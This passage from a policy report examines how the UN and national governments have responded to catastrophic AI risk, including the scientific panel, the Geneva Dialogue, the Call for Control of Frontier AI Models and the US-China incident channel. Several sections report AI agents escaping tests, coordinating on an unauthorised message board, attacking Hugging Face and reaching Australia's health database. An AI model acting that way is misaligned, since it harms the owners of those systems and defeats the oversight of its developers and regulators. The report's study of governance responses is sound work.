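Some of these proposals conflict. Bengio's licensing would be hard to combine with much wider open-source release, because a government can suspend a licence but cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. But all four speakers wanted companies or governments to disclose more about incidents, and Xinhua's summary of their speeches shows that their positions were close. Incident reporting is therefore a good subject on which to seek national positions. The UN could ask each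 government which incidents companies should report, to whom and how quickly. Toravia's cabinet answered that question with its 72-hour rule.

The meeting was only a briefing, and Xinhua reported no resolution or agreed statement afterwards.

The Council is also badly equipped to take the subject further. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired*, it has no regular access to technical advice on AI and no systematic way of using the expertise that other parts of the UN are building. A new committee would need the permanent members to agree, which they do not, so the Center recommends adapting what exists, for example through recurring briefings.

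The Center does think the debates have an effect, because governments put their views on record and phrases they repeat, such as "meaningful human control", can slowly turn into customary law. This is a fair point about military AI, where diplomats have used that phrase for more than a decade, but frontier AI has no equivalent phrase yet. Normally, only the fifteen members and their guests speak at a briefing.

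### Two resolutions and a compact

The United States and China each sponsored a General Assembly resolution on AI in 2024. The American resolution, adopted in March, was the Assembly's first on the subject and encouraged governments to make AI "safe, secure and trustworthy". The Chinese resolution, adopted in July, dealt with capacity-building. Each had more than 120 sponsors and passed without a vote. Both concerned AI for development, on which almost everyone could agree, and neither gave governments a question to answer or a deadline.

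World leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact that September as an annex to the Pact for the Future, a broader declaration. The Compact is not binding and covers internet access, data and online safety as well as AI. In it, governments agreed to set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI governance, both of which an advisory body appointed by Guterres had recommended.

Costa Rica and Spain then led nearly a year of negotiations over how the two new bodies would work. The Assembly adopted the result, Resolution 79/325, on 26 August 2025. BISI's *AI Governance Discussions in the UNGA* notes that the resolution is not binding and predicts more friction once the bodies start to receive money.

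### A panel of forty

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI collects and weighs existing evidence about AI's capabilities and its possible benefits and harms. Its reports are meant to inform policy without telling governments what to choose. The panel cannot inspect companies or demand data from them, and it covers only civilian AI.

Guterres invited nominations and proposed forty people, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the list by a large majority, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against, according to the Associated Press's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026). The co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. In June they briefed the Assembly on the panel's first months. The UN's *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a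 briefing* (2026) includes an automatic transcript of the briefing.

The members include physicists, doctors, lawyers and philosophers. They divided themselves into seven working groups:

- advances in AI itself
- uses in science, health, education and farming
- the economy and jobs
- security and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
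- management, capacity-building and reliability

Catastrophic risk has no group of its own and falls mainly under the first and fourth groups. It shares the panel's time with subjects on which more governments already have views.

Most panel members attended two or three meetings a week. They met in person in Madrid in April, less than three months before their first report was due, and Bengio considered the meeting vital. He asked ambassadors to keep funding such retreats and said the panel would appreciate any contribution. Since the panel has to ask for travel money, it is unlikely to be able to run its own tests on frontier systems.

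Ressa also said that when forty scientists from different countries must agree, they "build toward the center", so governments should read the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She added that the panel faces pressure from politics and from an industry that funds much of the field, and that developing countries had pushed hard for the panel's independence during the negotiations.

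The panel could partly make up for missing national expertise. A health ministry with no AI specialists can now read an assessment that neither OpenAI nor the American government wrote. But the panel's forty members come from 33 countries, so about 160 UN member states have no citizen on it, and panelists do not work for their governments. A country still needs someone at home who can work out what the report means for local hospitals, banks or power stations.

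### What it found about catastrophic risk

The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after the Assembly had appointed its members. Shortly afterwards, Bengio summarised its message on catastrophic risk for the UN's news service. He said there is growing evidence that AI systems deceive people, and that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable ones will not cause catastrophic harm, either on their own or in the hands of malicious users (Kawamori, in *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*).

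A government can learn from this that nobody can assure it that the harm won't happen, but not how likely the harm is. Ministers who accept the science could still disagree about whether to make developers prove their systems safe before releasing them or to wait for better evidence. Both positions are consistent with the science, so a scientific report cannot replace a national position.

Guterres drew three warnings from the report: AI was advancing too fast for institutions, a few companies and countries held too much power, and people could no longer tell truth from fabrication. Loss of control came up only within the first, when he said AI systems were making choices "with less and less human oversight". Annalena Baerbock, then the Assembly's president, came close to calling for national expertise. She highlighted a different conclusion, that every next step needed sustained investment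 in states' own capacity to shape, evaluate and deploy AI.

Governments that wanted more detail on catastrophic risk could already turn to the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chairs. It grew out of the 2023 Bletchley summit, involves more than a hundred experts and deals only with general-purpose AI. But the whole Assembly created the UN panel, so a government cannot easily dismiss it as a project of rich countries.

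The panel can also publish short thematic briefs between its annual reports. In September it used one to describe how OpenAI's agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board before attacking Hugging Face, according to the Center on International Cooperation. The brief came out about two months after the attack, as leaders were arriving in New York.

### Two days in Geneva

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance met for the first time on 6 and 7 July 2026. Its co-chairs were the Estonian ambassador, Rein Tammsaar, and Egriselda López of El Salvador, who also chairs the UN's new cyber mechanism. According to the UN's *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, an automatic transcript of the co-chairs' press briefing, more than 4,000 people took part and the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions.

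The Assembly had prescribed seven topics, which the co-chairs grouped into four discussions. Guterres told the opening session that 193 nations were taking part together. Tammsaar acknowledged the same day that some were missing, though he thought attendance was far better than it would have been a few years earlier. He said Guterres had told him that more than a hundred countries had played no part in AI affairs until recently.

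A journalist asked whether the meeting would produce anything concrete, such as a joint statement. López said there would be a summary, which she and Tammsaar would write themselves, so no government had to agree to it. She also named the AI Partnership Hub, a voluntary platform where governments and others can list projects they are already running.

Guterres used the occasion to announce or promote several plans of his own:

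- He asked for common baselines for frontier systems, with shared methods for evaluating them.
- He launched a child safety pledge, under which companies would have to test any system that children can reach.
- He said that more than 20 states had nominated centres for a UN-supported network on AI capacity-building.
- He promised the Assembly recommendations for a global fund to pay for skills, data and computing power.

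The fund could matter most to poor countries, but Baerbock could not say how large it would be. She expected the Assembly to set it up before the next Dialogue. The rules governments write for the fund will determine whether any of the money also pays for national expertise on catastrophic risk.

Catastrophic risk was on the agenda in Geneva but did not dominate it. When a reporter asked Baerbock and Tammsaar what kept them awake at night, both talked about protecting children. Most governments probably have the same worry, because parents and voters already see chatbots harming teenagers.

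### New York in 2027

The second Dialogue is to take place in New York in 2027, with two new co-chairs. By then the panel should have published its first full annual report. López said that member states would use that evidence and the Geneva summary to decide on "common understandings" about AI governance. These would feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, also due in 2027.

The common understandings will be the first thing governments have had to negotiate in this process since the panel's terms. Negotiating them could lead states to form positions on frontier AI, as negotiating the HIV declaration led them to form positions on whom to name. But the understandings are supposed to identify priorities, and diplomats who want an easy agreement can choose child safety and capacity-building and leave out loss of control. The 2016 declaration on drug resistance won wide support in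 much the same way.

Small delegations may not be able to take part properly. In November 2026 Zambia complained that developing countries had no secured funding for the New York meeting.

### The vote on Russia's draft

Zambia was explaining why it had abstained on a Russian draft resolution in the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions and includes every UN member state. The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to a UN press release cited in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ gave 42 abstentions in *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), but the UN's count is the better one to use.

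The text looked mild. It affirmed the UN's role in discussing the non-military use of AI in development, addressed support for the panel and the Dialogue, and said governments should protect human rights throughout an AI system's life. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua were co-sponsors.

Most of the objections were about procedure. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said the draft broke an earlier commitment and was an attempt to steer a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had discussed the substance. Canada, Australia and New Zealand also had mainly procedural complaints, and Britain pointed out that the text lacked consensus. The United States said the text favoured particular technologies. Russia denied any duplication, and its deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, accused Western states of using tricks to delay important decisions. Cuba argued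 that developing countries must help write the rules. Mexico voted in favour but asked everyone to respect the existing mandates of the panel and the Dialogue.

Nobody in these accounts mentioned loss of control or any other catastrophic risk. The vote made 183 governments choose a side, but a government could vote either way without having thought about frontier AI. Many of the 57 that voted no were defending the existing panel and Dialogue from what they saw as interference, so a no vote did not mean opposition to UN work on AI.

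Still, agreement had become harder since 2024, when the United States and China each got a resolution on AI adopted without a vote. If Russia and the EU cannot agree on a text that mostly praises existing institutions, they will have trouble reaching common understandings in 2027. The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December, but the same governments vote there, so the result is unlikely to be very different.

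Other texts have caused no such trouble, perhaps because they require even less. On 31 August 2026 the Assembly adopted a proposal by Tajikistan to create an International Day of Safe, Secure and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence, according to International Diplomat's *Adoption by the United Nations General Assembly of the Resolution*. The day will first be observed in 2027.

### The proposal for a special session

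The most ambitious plan for the UN came from outside its official bodies, in a report on artificial general intelligence published in May 2025 by the expert panel that the Club of Rome later quoted. The panel wrote it for the Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, a group of former Assembly presidents. Jerome Glenn, head of the Millennium Project, a futures research organisation, chaired the panel. Its members included Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Xue Lan of China, Jaan Tallinn of Estonia, Renan Araujo of Brazil and José Jaime Villalobos of Costa Rica, according to The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025).

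They argued that AI could match or surpass people across a broad range of tasks within the decade. Such AI might speed up science and improve public health, but it could also escape human control and threaten humanity's existence. They concluded that governments had to act together and soon, under UN leadership, and should begin with an Assembly session devoted to the subject.

Urgency gives governments a reason to act, but the argument does not show that a special session would make them do so. The 2001 session on HIV led to years of national reporting, but the 2020 session on COVID-19 did not. Much would therefore depend on the text of an AI session, and the same delegations that disagreed over Russia's draft would negotiate it.

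A special session could still adopt a declaration that sets dates, ask every government for a plan or a report, and schedule a review, none of which the Dialogue in Geneva could do. The Assembly can also make such requests in an ordinary resolution, and heads of government might add mostly publicity. That publicity would be useful if it helped an official persuade the finance ministry to pay for two AI specialists.

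The panel sent its report to the President of the Assembly, and the Millennium Project expected official briefings within months. By November 2025 the Millennium Project reported briefings at side events, a dinner with the Assembly's president and translations that made the report available in nine languages. The Assembly created its scientific panel three months after the report came out, but did so to carry out a promise from the 2024 Compact. In March 2026 the Club of Rome was still asking for an Assembly session. There is no public sign that the 97 governments needed to call one have asked for it.

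Bengio has warned the UN about loss of control as a briefer to the Security Council, as a member of Glenn's panel and as co-chair of the scientific panel, so a diplomat who hears the warning three times may be hearing only Bengio's judgement. The preliminary report carries more weight than the speeches because 39 other people had to accept it.

### What governments had to submit

None of these steps required states to submit a view, plan or report on civilian AI, though governments could contribute voluntarily in several ways.

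| What a government could do | Known response |
|---|---|
| Vote on the scientific panel's members | Large majority in favour, two against |
| Send a written submission to the Geneva Dialogue | More than 1,500, from governments and everyone else together |
| Nominate a centre for the capacity-building network | More than 20 states |
| Vote on Russia's draft | 183 states |

The 1,500 submissions are the closest thing to a collection of national positions, but most cannot have come from governments. Even if all 193 member states had sent one each, their submissions would make up about an eighth of the total.

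Toravia, the invented country, could have joined the consensus in 2024, voted for the panel, spoken in Geneva and voted with its usual allies on Russia's draft without asking any ministry about loss of control.

In December 2024, the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on military uses of AI, a year after making the same request about autonomous weapons. It could request views on loss of control, or on reporting AI incidents, in one paragraph of its next resolution on civilian AI.

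## What states now say, know and do about catastrophic AI risk

The UN has not asked governments what they think about loss of control over AI, so the evidence comes from their speeches, joint statements and laws. By December 2026, 20 states had signed a fairly specific text on frontier AI, and about a dozen had a body meant to test advanced systems. Only the European Union had anything close to a binding rule on loss of control.

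### What 128 speeches show

In the Assembly's general debate, the number of statements that mentioned AI rose from about 39 in 2023 to 128 in 2026. These counts may be based on different methods. A search for "artificial intelligence" would miss a leader who talked only about algorithms, and could miss President Trump, who dislikes the word AI and calls the technology "super intelligence", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Still, a difference in method is unlikely to explain so large a rise.

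The total does not separate warnings about loss of control from requests for cheaper computing power. According to the UN's own summary, quoted by the Center on International Cooperation, questions of "control, accountability and equitable access" were prominent. "Control" could mean control by a government, a company or any human at all. Governments had heard the warning about loss of control, because Guterres named runaway AI as one of three existential threats a few days before the session opened.

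A government can also describe the danger vividly without saying what it wants to do about it. In *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security*, a speech to the Security Council in September 2025, Britain's deputy prime minister, David Lammy, said superintelligence was "on the horizon". He warned that malign actors could get new chemical and biological weapons. He said the only way forward was "resilience", by which he meant learning to use AI and embedding it safely in society. The speech leaves unclear whether Britain would support a duty to test models before release.

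### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

A better measure than the speeches is a joint statement that Finland and Norway led. Finland published it on 21 September 2026, two days before the Security Council met on frontier AI. The text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), says that capable AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. It then makes a request of each of three groups:

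- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by people with enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI crosses certain thresholds of capability.

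Counts of the signatories range from 20 to 22. The document carries 22 names, but one is Ursula von der Leyen of the European Commission and two are Finland's president and prime minister, so only 20 states are represented. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU*, probably counted Finland twice. Later totals may also be higher because the list remained open and more leaders signed.

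Eleven of the 20 governments that signed are European. The others are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. No Latin American or Caribbean government signed, and neither did Japan, India or any permanent member of the Security Council. Britain's absence may not mean that it disagrees, because its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency.

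The Call only just counts as a national position, because states disagree about mandatory testing and a rival could quote the text back to the German chancellor. Its signatories ask companies for mandatory testing, but none promises to pass a law requiring it. The Call sets no deadline for reporting an incident, does not specify who should receive the report and does not define a serious incident, so it is less precise than Toravia's invented 72-hour rule. The idea of convening states at a threshold is new and could be useful, but the text specifies no threshold, and "explore" does not commit any signatory to an institution.

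The signatories also gave up little by signing. Eight of the 20 belong to the EU, whose AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to test them. Companies in the United States and China build most of those models, so the signatories were mainly asking for limits on other countries' firms. States that support a treaty on autonomous weapons but have no such weapons are in much the same position.

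### The Paris declaration

On 9 November France signed a second text, the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), with five states that had signed the Call: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies joined them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI, but Google, Meta and the Chinese developers did not.

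The Call says only that AI must remain under human direction and control, whereas the Paris text explicitly mentions "loss of control". The Paris text also lists dangerous misuse in cyber attacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They also promise to publish their evaluation results in a standard format, except for sensitive findings, and to create a public repository that could include test methods and risk assessments.

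They also commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with oversight by those authorities and independent evaluation. For a company, this is a stronger promise than publishing its own safety policy, but its value depends on whether the national authority exists and has set a standard. An existing body may also lack enforcement powers, as Canada's evaluation institute does.

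The declaration is more specific than the Call, and far fewer governments signed it. The same happened with autonomous weapons. The comparison is not quite fair, because the declaration came out of one day's discussions in Paris and other governments could still join. But the companies signed only the declaration, and they hold the models that everyone else wants to test.

### Washington and Beijing

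The United States opposes international control of AI for reasons that go beyond a dislike of the UN. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said the same month that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that he has also repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity.

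Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a fuller argument in November, saying that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyber attacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If he is right, a rule that American companies obey and Chinese companies evade would leave everyone less safe. The argument is much weaker for loss of control, because the agents that escaped their tests in the summer of 2026 were American.

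China supports shared rules with the UN at the centre. President Xi Jinping said during his September visit to Washington that AI must develop under human control. Working through the UN also serves China's interests. The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips and tightened the rules again in November, while most UN members want wider access to the technology. China can usually find more support in the General Assembly than the United States can on that issue.

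Beijing has been less clear about what it would ask of its own developers. Bessent expected the US-China talks to cover checks on advanced models before release. China's public summary of the talks mentioned risks and benefits in general but not these checks, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

### Governments further from the frontier

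Many other governments are more concerned with getting a fair share of AI's benefits, as Schwab and colleagues acknowledge. These governments want computing power, skills and systems that work in local languages. A country that imports all its AI can't license the developer, and may fear that limits on frontier systems will restrict what it is allowed to buy. The Call says that stronger oversight must not widen the gap between countries in access to AI, which probably made it easier for Kenya and South Africa to sign.

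The table compares five governments' response to the Call with their own rules, which Schwab and colleagues recorded as of 30 July 2026.

| Government | Original signatory of the Call? | Rules at home |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Yes | A bill that would put demanding duties on developers, still in committee |
| South Africa | Yes | None within the study's scope; the government withdrew a draft AI policy in April 2026 |
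| Singapore | Yes | Detailed methods for testing AI, which companies may ignore |
| India | No | Guidelines asking for human approval of critical autonomous actions |
| Brazil | No | A general AI bill in its fourth year before the legislature; binding rules only for courts, elections and certain crimes |

Kenya's signature is the most credible, because its bill would also create a commissioner with power to enforce the rules. South Africa's domestic preparations fall short of its international promises. Singapore, which the UN lists among small island developing states, has gone further by promising that the government itself will test frontier models. India's reason for avoiding penalties is that companies may report incidents more openly if they do not expect a fine.

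Other governments care more about who writes the rules than about what the rules require. In the comments on Russia's draft resolution that EconoTimes reported, Cuba and Mexico discussed the UN process, not whether a developer should have to prove that people can shut its system down.

Twenty-three governments have a definite view on whether states should set common rules for frontier AI, counting the 20 signatories, France, the United States and China. If von der Leyen's signature also counts for the EU's other members, the total is about 40, including 18 counted only through the EU. That is close to the 37 states that have published a position on cyber law since 2012, but signing a one-page statement takes much less work than writing a legal paper. A few more governments, such as Britain's and South Korea's, surely have views but are not included in either total.

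### Who can test a frontier system

Britain has one of the strongest claims to national expertise. Lammy told the Council that its AI Security Institute had more dedicated researchers than any other such body in the world. The institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025. In July 2026 it reported that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real systems and people during its tests. Schwab and colleagues note that it recorded nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs. The British government therefore had evidence about loss of control from its own institute as well as from companies.

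The institute tests only the models that companies choose to submit. No law requires them to submit any, so a developer that disliked the institute's findings could stop cooperating. But companies also benefit from the tests, because the institute finds weaknesses they have missed, and the arrangement may therefore be more stable than its voluntary basis suggests.

Schwab and colleagues found evaluation bodies in eleven of their twenty jurisdictions: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Germany, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Switzerland. The United States and China, which the study leaves out, also have them. Their resources vary widely. Canada promised its institute C$50 million over five years, while the EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, many of them working on other parts of AI policy. A government that has created such a body may still be unable to assess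 a new frontier model at short notice.

Only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds, but it still needs help assessing loss of control, and has hired METR, an American non-profit evaluator, to support its methods. METR still counts as national expertise in the strict sense, because it is neither a government nor a developer and is on call to the AI Office. But outside evaluators have had trouble with access too, and by the summer of 2026 they were complaining that companies granted it inconsistently and for days rather than weeks.

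Most other countries rely for information on the UN panel, the International AI Safety Report, friendly governments and the companies themselves. Even a country with an institute can depend on a company's account. The intrusion into Australia's health statistics database happened in June 2026, during an internal exercise at OpenAI, and the prime minister disclosed it about three months later. OpenAI itself reported no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records.

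Zambia's abstention over funding for the next Dialogue shows that some governments are far from having experts they can call on. Zambia already has diplomats in New York, where the Dialogue will meet, so the money would presumably bring specialists from Lusaka. A government that can't afford a specialist's airfare is unlikely to pay for a team that tests AI systems all year. The Call promises every region access to expertise but doesn't specify an amount of funding or a donor.

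### Twenty jurisdictions and their laws

The best evidence on follow-through comes from the study of middle powers by Schwab and colleagues. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, they searched for laws, official guidance, strategies and bills that deal with general-purpose AI. They worked from the original texts and had outside experts check the findings for each jurisdiction. They also recorded when a completed search found no rule, so their results distinguish those cases from missing data.

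The study found 101 relevant documents with 382 provisions on assessing risks, testing systems, banning certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. It covers only civilian rules and records what the texts require, not whether anyone obeys them. It also includes only jurisdictions with some weight in AI policy, so the roughly 150 countries it leaves out have probably done less on average.

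Very few of the provisions deal with loss of control. Eleven of those on risk assessment mention it, and nine of these are either EU rules that apply before a model's release or tasks that governments have given their own authorities. Of 136 provisions on testing, only four cover whether people can stop or override a system, three in the Australian state of New South Wales and one in India.

South Korea is the only jurisdiction outside the EU with a binding law on the companies that build these models. It covers developers above a set level of computing power, but does not name loss of control or help with weapons of mass destruction among the risks they must manage. A developer could therefore comply while concentrating on threats to infrastructure, health or financial stability.

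Four governments have tried to limit loss of control directly, and each has described it differently.

| Where | What the text asks for | Force |
|---|---|---|
| European Union, code of practice | Developers do not proceed while the risk is unacceptable | Voluntary, but explains duties in the AI Act |
| New South Wales, assessment framework | Limits on self-replication; real-time kill switches | Compulsory for state agencies |
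| India, governance guidelines | Human approval of critical autonomous actions | Advisory |
| United Arab Emirates, ethics documents | AI does not hurt or deceive people autonomously | Advisory |

No two of these texts set the same threshold. A system that copied itself to another server would plainly breach the New South Wales rule if a state agency were using it, but under the Emirati text someone would first have to decide whether it had hurt or deceived anybody. Negotiators who wanted to base an international rule on existing national practice would have almost no common standard to start from. They would have even less to draw on for weapons, because the study recorded only one ban dealing with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and none on AI's ability to carry out cyber attacks.

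The rules also rely heavily on companies to police themselves. Of the 136 provisions on testing, 90 allow self-assessment, while 30 allow or require an independent evaluator. Of the 127 bans, 56 percent do not specify who would detect a breach.

### The Call compared with signatories' own rules

The study covers seven of the Call's 20 states. Canada, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates had no duty to report serious AI incidents, although the Call asks governments to share such reports. The study found no binding duty on developers in Australia, Kenya or Singapore, and Germany relies on EU law.

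Even the EU falls short of the Call that von der Leyen signed. Its signatories want independent evaluation before release, but developers can meet the AI Act's testing duty without an outside evaluator. The Act does require the makers of the riskiest models to report serious incidents or face fines, but they must report only "without undue delay", not by a fixed deadline.

None of the twenty jurisdictions legally requires anyone to report a near miss. This matters because the summer's incidents happened during testing, and if an escape caused no serious harm, a developer could argue that it was only a near miss. Under the EU's voluntary code, the developer is the first to judge whether a near miss seriously undermines its safety case. South Korea's voluntary guidance for financial companies is stricter, and says they should report as soon as an AI incident that could threaten the financial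 system seems possible.

The researchers finished collecting rules seven weeks before the Call, so these gaps do not show that the signatories broke their word. Few legislatures could have passed a law between September and December. A fair test would repeat the study in 2028 and check whether the 20 signatories have moved faster than similar countries that did not sign.

### An alert channel between two rivals

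The United States and China, which have the leading AI developers, took the most important practical step of the autumn. During Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

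The US and Chinese accounts of the agreement differ slightly. The White House referred to "SI incidents", where SI stands for super intelligence, and said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026". The Chinese text uses "AI incidents" and "in November 2026". The difference between "SI" and "AI" would matter if one side thought the channel covered only the most advanced systems and the other thought it covered all AI.

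Before Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also wanted the channel to allow quick notice of a serious incident. But public statements do not define a serious incident or specify who will answer the messages or what the other side should do next. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche's fear, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that without shared criteria one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks cooperation might begin with sharing non-sensitive technical information.

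Suppose an American model escapes during a test and starts probing computers at a Chinese bank. Without a warning, Chinese officials might treat this as an American cyber operation. A call within the hour would help only if someone in Washington already knew about the escape and had permission to admit it. The channel would therefore be of little use to China unless American companies reported escapes to their own government quickly.

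In Shenzhen the leaders also agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. According to AsiaOne, Bessent first said this applied to "any military decisions", then spoke of "major" military operations. The narrower version would not cover a drone that picks its own target in a small attack. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

The channel is only a start on follow-through, because neither government has publicly shown that it has the staff or procedures to run it. It does show that the United States will make commitments on AI risk to a rival while refusing a global institution. Either government can leave the arrangement at will, and other countries have no vote in it and do not receive the warnings.

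### What prompted governments to act

The incidents of summer 2026 explain more of this activity than UN meetings do. Euronews' *Leaders push for stronger AI safeguards at UN* (2026) says AI drew attention at the Assembly because systems had escaped human control and company insiders had given warnings. The Finnish President's text of the Call gives similar reasons and does not mention any UN report or meeting. By the test Finnemore applied to the founding documents of science councils, the UN had little influence on the Call's content.

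The leaders' upcoming gathering in New York did help with the timing, because it gave Finland and Norway a date to work towards and an audience. The UN's scientific panel and the Geneva Dialogue, both in early July, had not led so many leaders to make a comparable statement. They may have made some governments readier to sign one after the incidents, but the Call came only once ministers had a recent failure to point to. Ebola similarly led governments to find soldiers and money faster.

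The Paris declaration is better evidence of UN influence, because it names the Security Council's September meeting among the efforts it builds on. It also names the Call, the G7's work on AI and the companies' safety commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit. France organised both the Council meeting and the Paris gathering, so if it already wanted a declaration, it might have pursued one without the Council. But the Council meeting put frontier AI on the agenda of fifteen governments and brought them into a discussion with Altman and Amodei, the chief executives of two companies that later signed.

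The UN probably did not cause the agreement between Trump and Xi. Xi's visit began on the day the Council met, and EconoTimes reports that the incident channel built on an earlier plan between the two countries. Bessent described the channel as a way to manage shared risks and avoid misunderstandings between rivals, and those reasons would have existed without a UN briefing.

The series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in 2023 did more than the UN to build national expertise. Britain announced its AI safety institute around the time of that summit, and other governments then created similar bodies and connected them in a network. Most of these institutes existed before the UN's own panel first met in 2026. The summits had an advantage over the UN because a small group of willing governments could agree on a technical task without settling who should govern AI for everyone.

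The EU has had more influence on national laws than either. A Chilean expert told Schwab and colleagues that the government's revised AI bill closely followed the EU's AI Act. Switzerland has written very little AI law of its own, partly because its companies must follow the Act when they sell in the EU. The Act dates from 2024, before the incidents and before the UN had a scientific panel.

Whether a borrowed text becomes law then depends on domestic politics. In Chile, academics, companies and civil society groups opposed the revised bill at public hearings, and the government that took office in March 2026 has not pushed it forward. In Canada, an expert did not expect a general AI law, saying the government would rather regulate industry by industry and help companies sell the technology. Two months after that study closed, Canada's prime minister signed the Call for mandatory testing.

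## What produced follow-through, and whether advanced AI meets the same conditions

Governments have mostly given the UN what it asked for and little more. The table compares seven processes on national expertise, national positions and follow-through.

| Process | National expertise | National positions | Follow-through |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV/AIDS, from 2000 | Grew, often with outside help | Clear on which groups to name | Strong, but donors paid for much of it |
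| Drug resistance, from 2016 | More laboratories, many with foreign money | Few | Plans in most countries, budgets in few |
| Pandemics, from 2014 | Little measurable change | Detailed, mostly through blocs | Fast during Ebola, slow since |
| Resolution 1540, from 2004 | Grew most where experts visited | The Council asked for laws, not views | About half the possible measures by 2016 |
| Cyber operations, from 1998 | Grew in states that wrote a position | 37 states, or 102 with blocs | A contact directory, little restraint |
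| Autonomous weapons, from 2014 | Limited | 70 to 100 states | No treaty; few, if any, national limits |
| AI, from 2023 | About a dozen testing bodies, mostly begun outside the UN | 23 to 40 states, without a UN request | Very little outside the EU |

None of the seven did well on all three. Governments took their clearest positions on subjects that divided them, such as vaccine sharing, sovereignty over computer networks and autonomous weapons, which have had some of the weakest follow-through. Almost everyone agreed on drug resistance, so ministries could write plans without deciding anything difficult. Governments asked a precise question have to choose, but their answers may show that there is no agreement to carry out. Governments partly avoided this problem on HIV because they could pay for treatment without settling their argument over whom to name.

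The subjects may explain part of the pattern, since limits on weapons threaten a government's power and counting infections does not. States were only slightly more willing to report under a legally binding Security Council resolution than under a non-binding General Assembly declaration. Money and practical help made more difference than legal force, and expertise grew mostly where someone paid for it or worked alongside officials.

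### Five meetings, one clear success

Rodi and colleagues studied why some UN health meetings lead to action and others don't. They compared the first meetings on HIV (2001), non-communicable diseases (2011), drug resistance (2016), tuberculosis (2018) and universal health coverage, or affordable care for everyone (2019). They searched UN and WHO documents from 1990 to 2020, G7 and G20 statements, published research and health-spending databases. They also questioned WHO staff in New York and Geneva who had helped organise the meetings.

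The results of the UN high-level meetings on health were judged by four criteria: national commitments, international commitments, domestic financing and international financing. For HIV, all four improved. After the meetings on non-communicable diseases and drug resistance, commitments increased, but domestic financing stagnated and international financing grew too little. For tuberculosis, domestic financing grew, though not enough, and international financing stagnated. The meeting on health coverage was too recent to judge.

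From this comparison they proposed five conditions for success:

- broad agreement among governments
- involvement of the Secretary-General, the Security Council and other senior UN bodies
- emphasis on security and the economy, with backing from groups such as the G7
- support from campaigners, well-known champions and the public
- a declaration with specific, measurable targets and deadlines

The list closely matches the HIV campaign. Of the five subjects, only HIV had the Secretary-General's personal commitment, the Security Council's attention, extensive public support and many measurable targets. It was also the only one with a large result. With one success in five, nobody can tell which of these advantages mattered, or whether something not on the list mattered more. One obvious candidate is the effective treatment that doctors had by 2001, whose price was falling fast.

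Rodi and colleagues acknowledge that they studied few events, did not measure changes in individual countries and could not show that a meeting caused what followed. They also chose their four criteria after looking at the first data, which makes it easier to fit them to the results. Much of their evidence came from the UN system, and one of them worked for WHO at the UN. But they gave most of the credit to individual leaders and the public momentum behind them, a conclusion one would not expect from people promoting UN meetings.

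### Tuberculosis had exact targets

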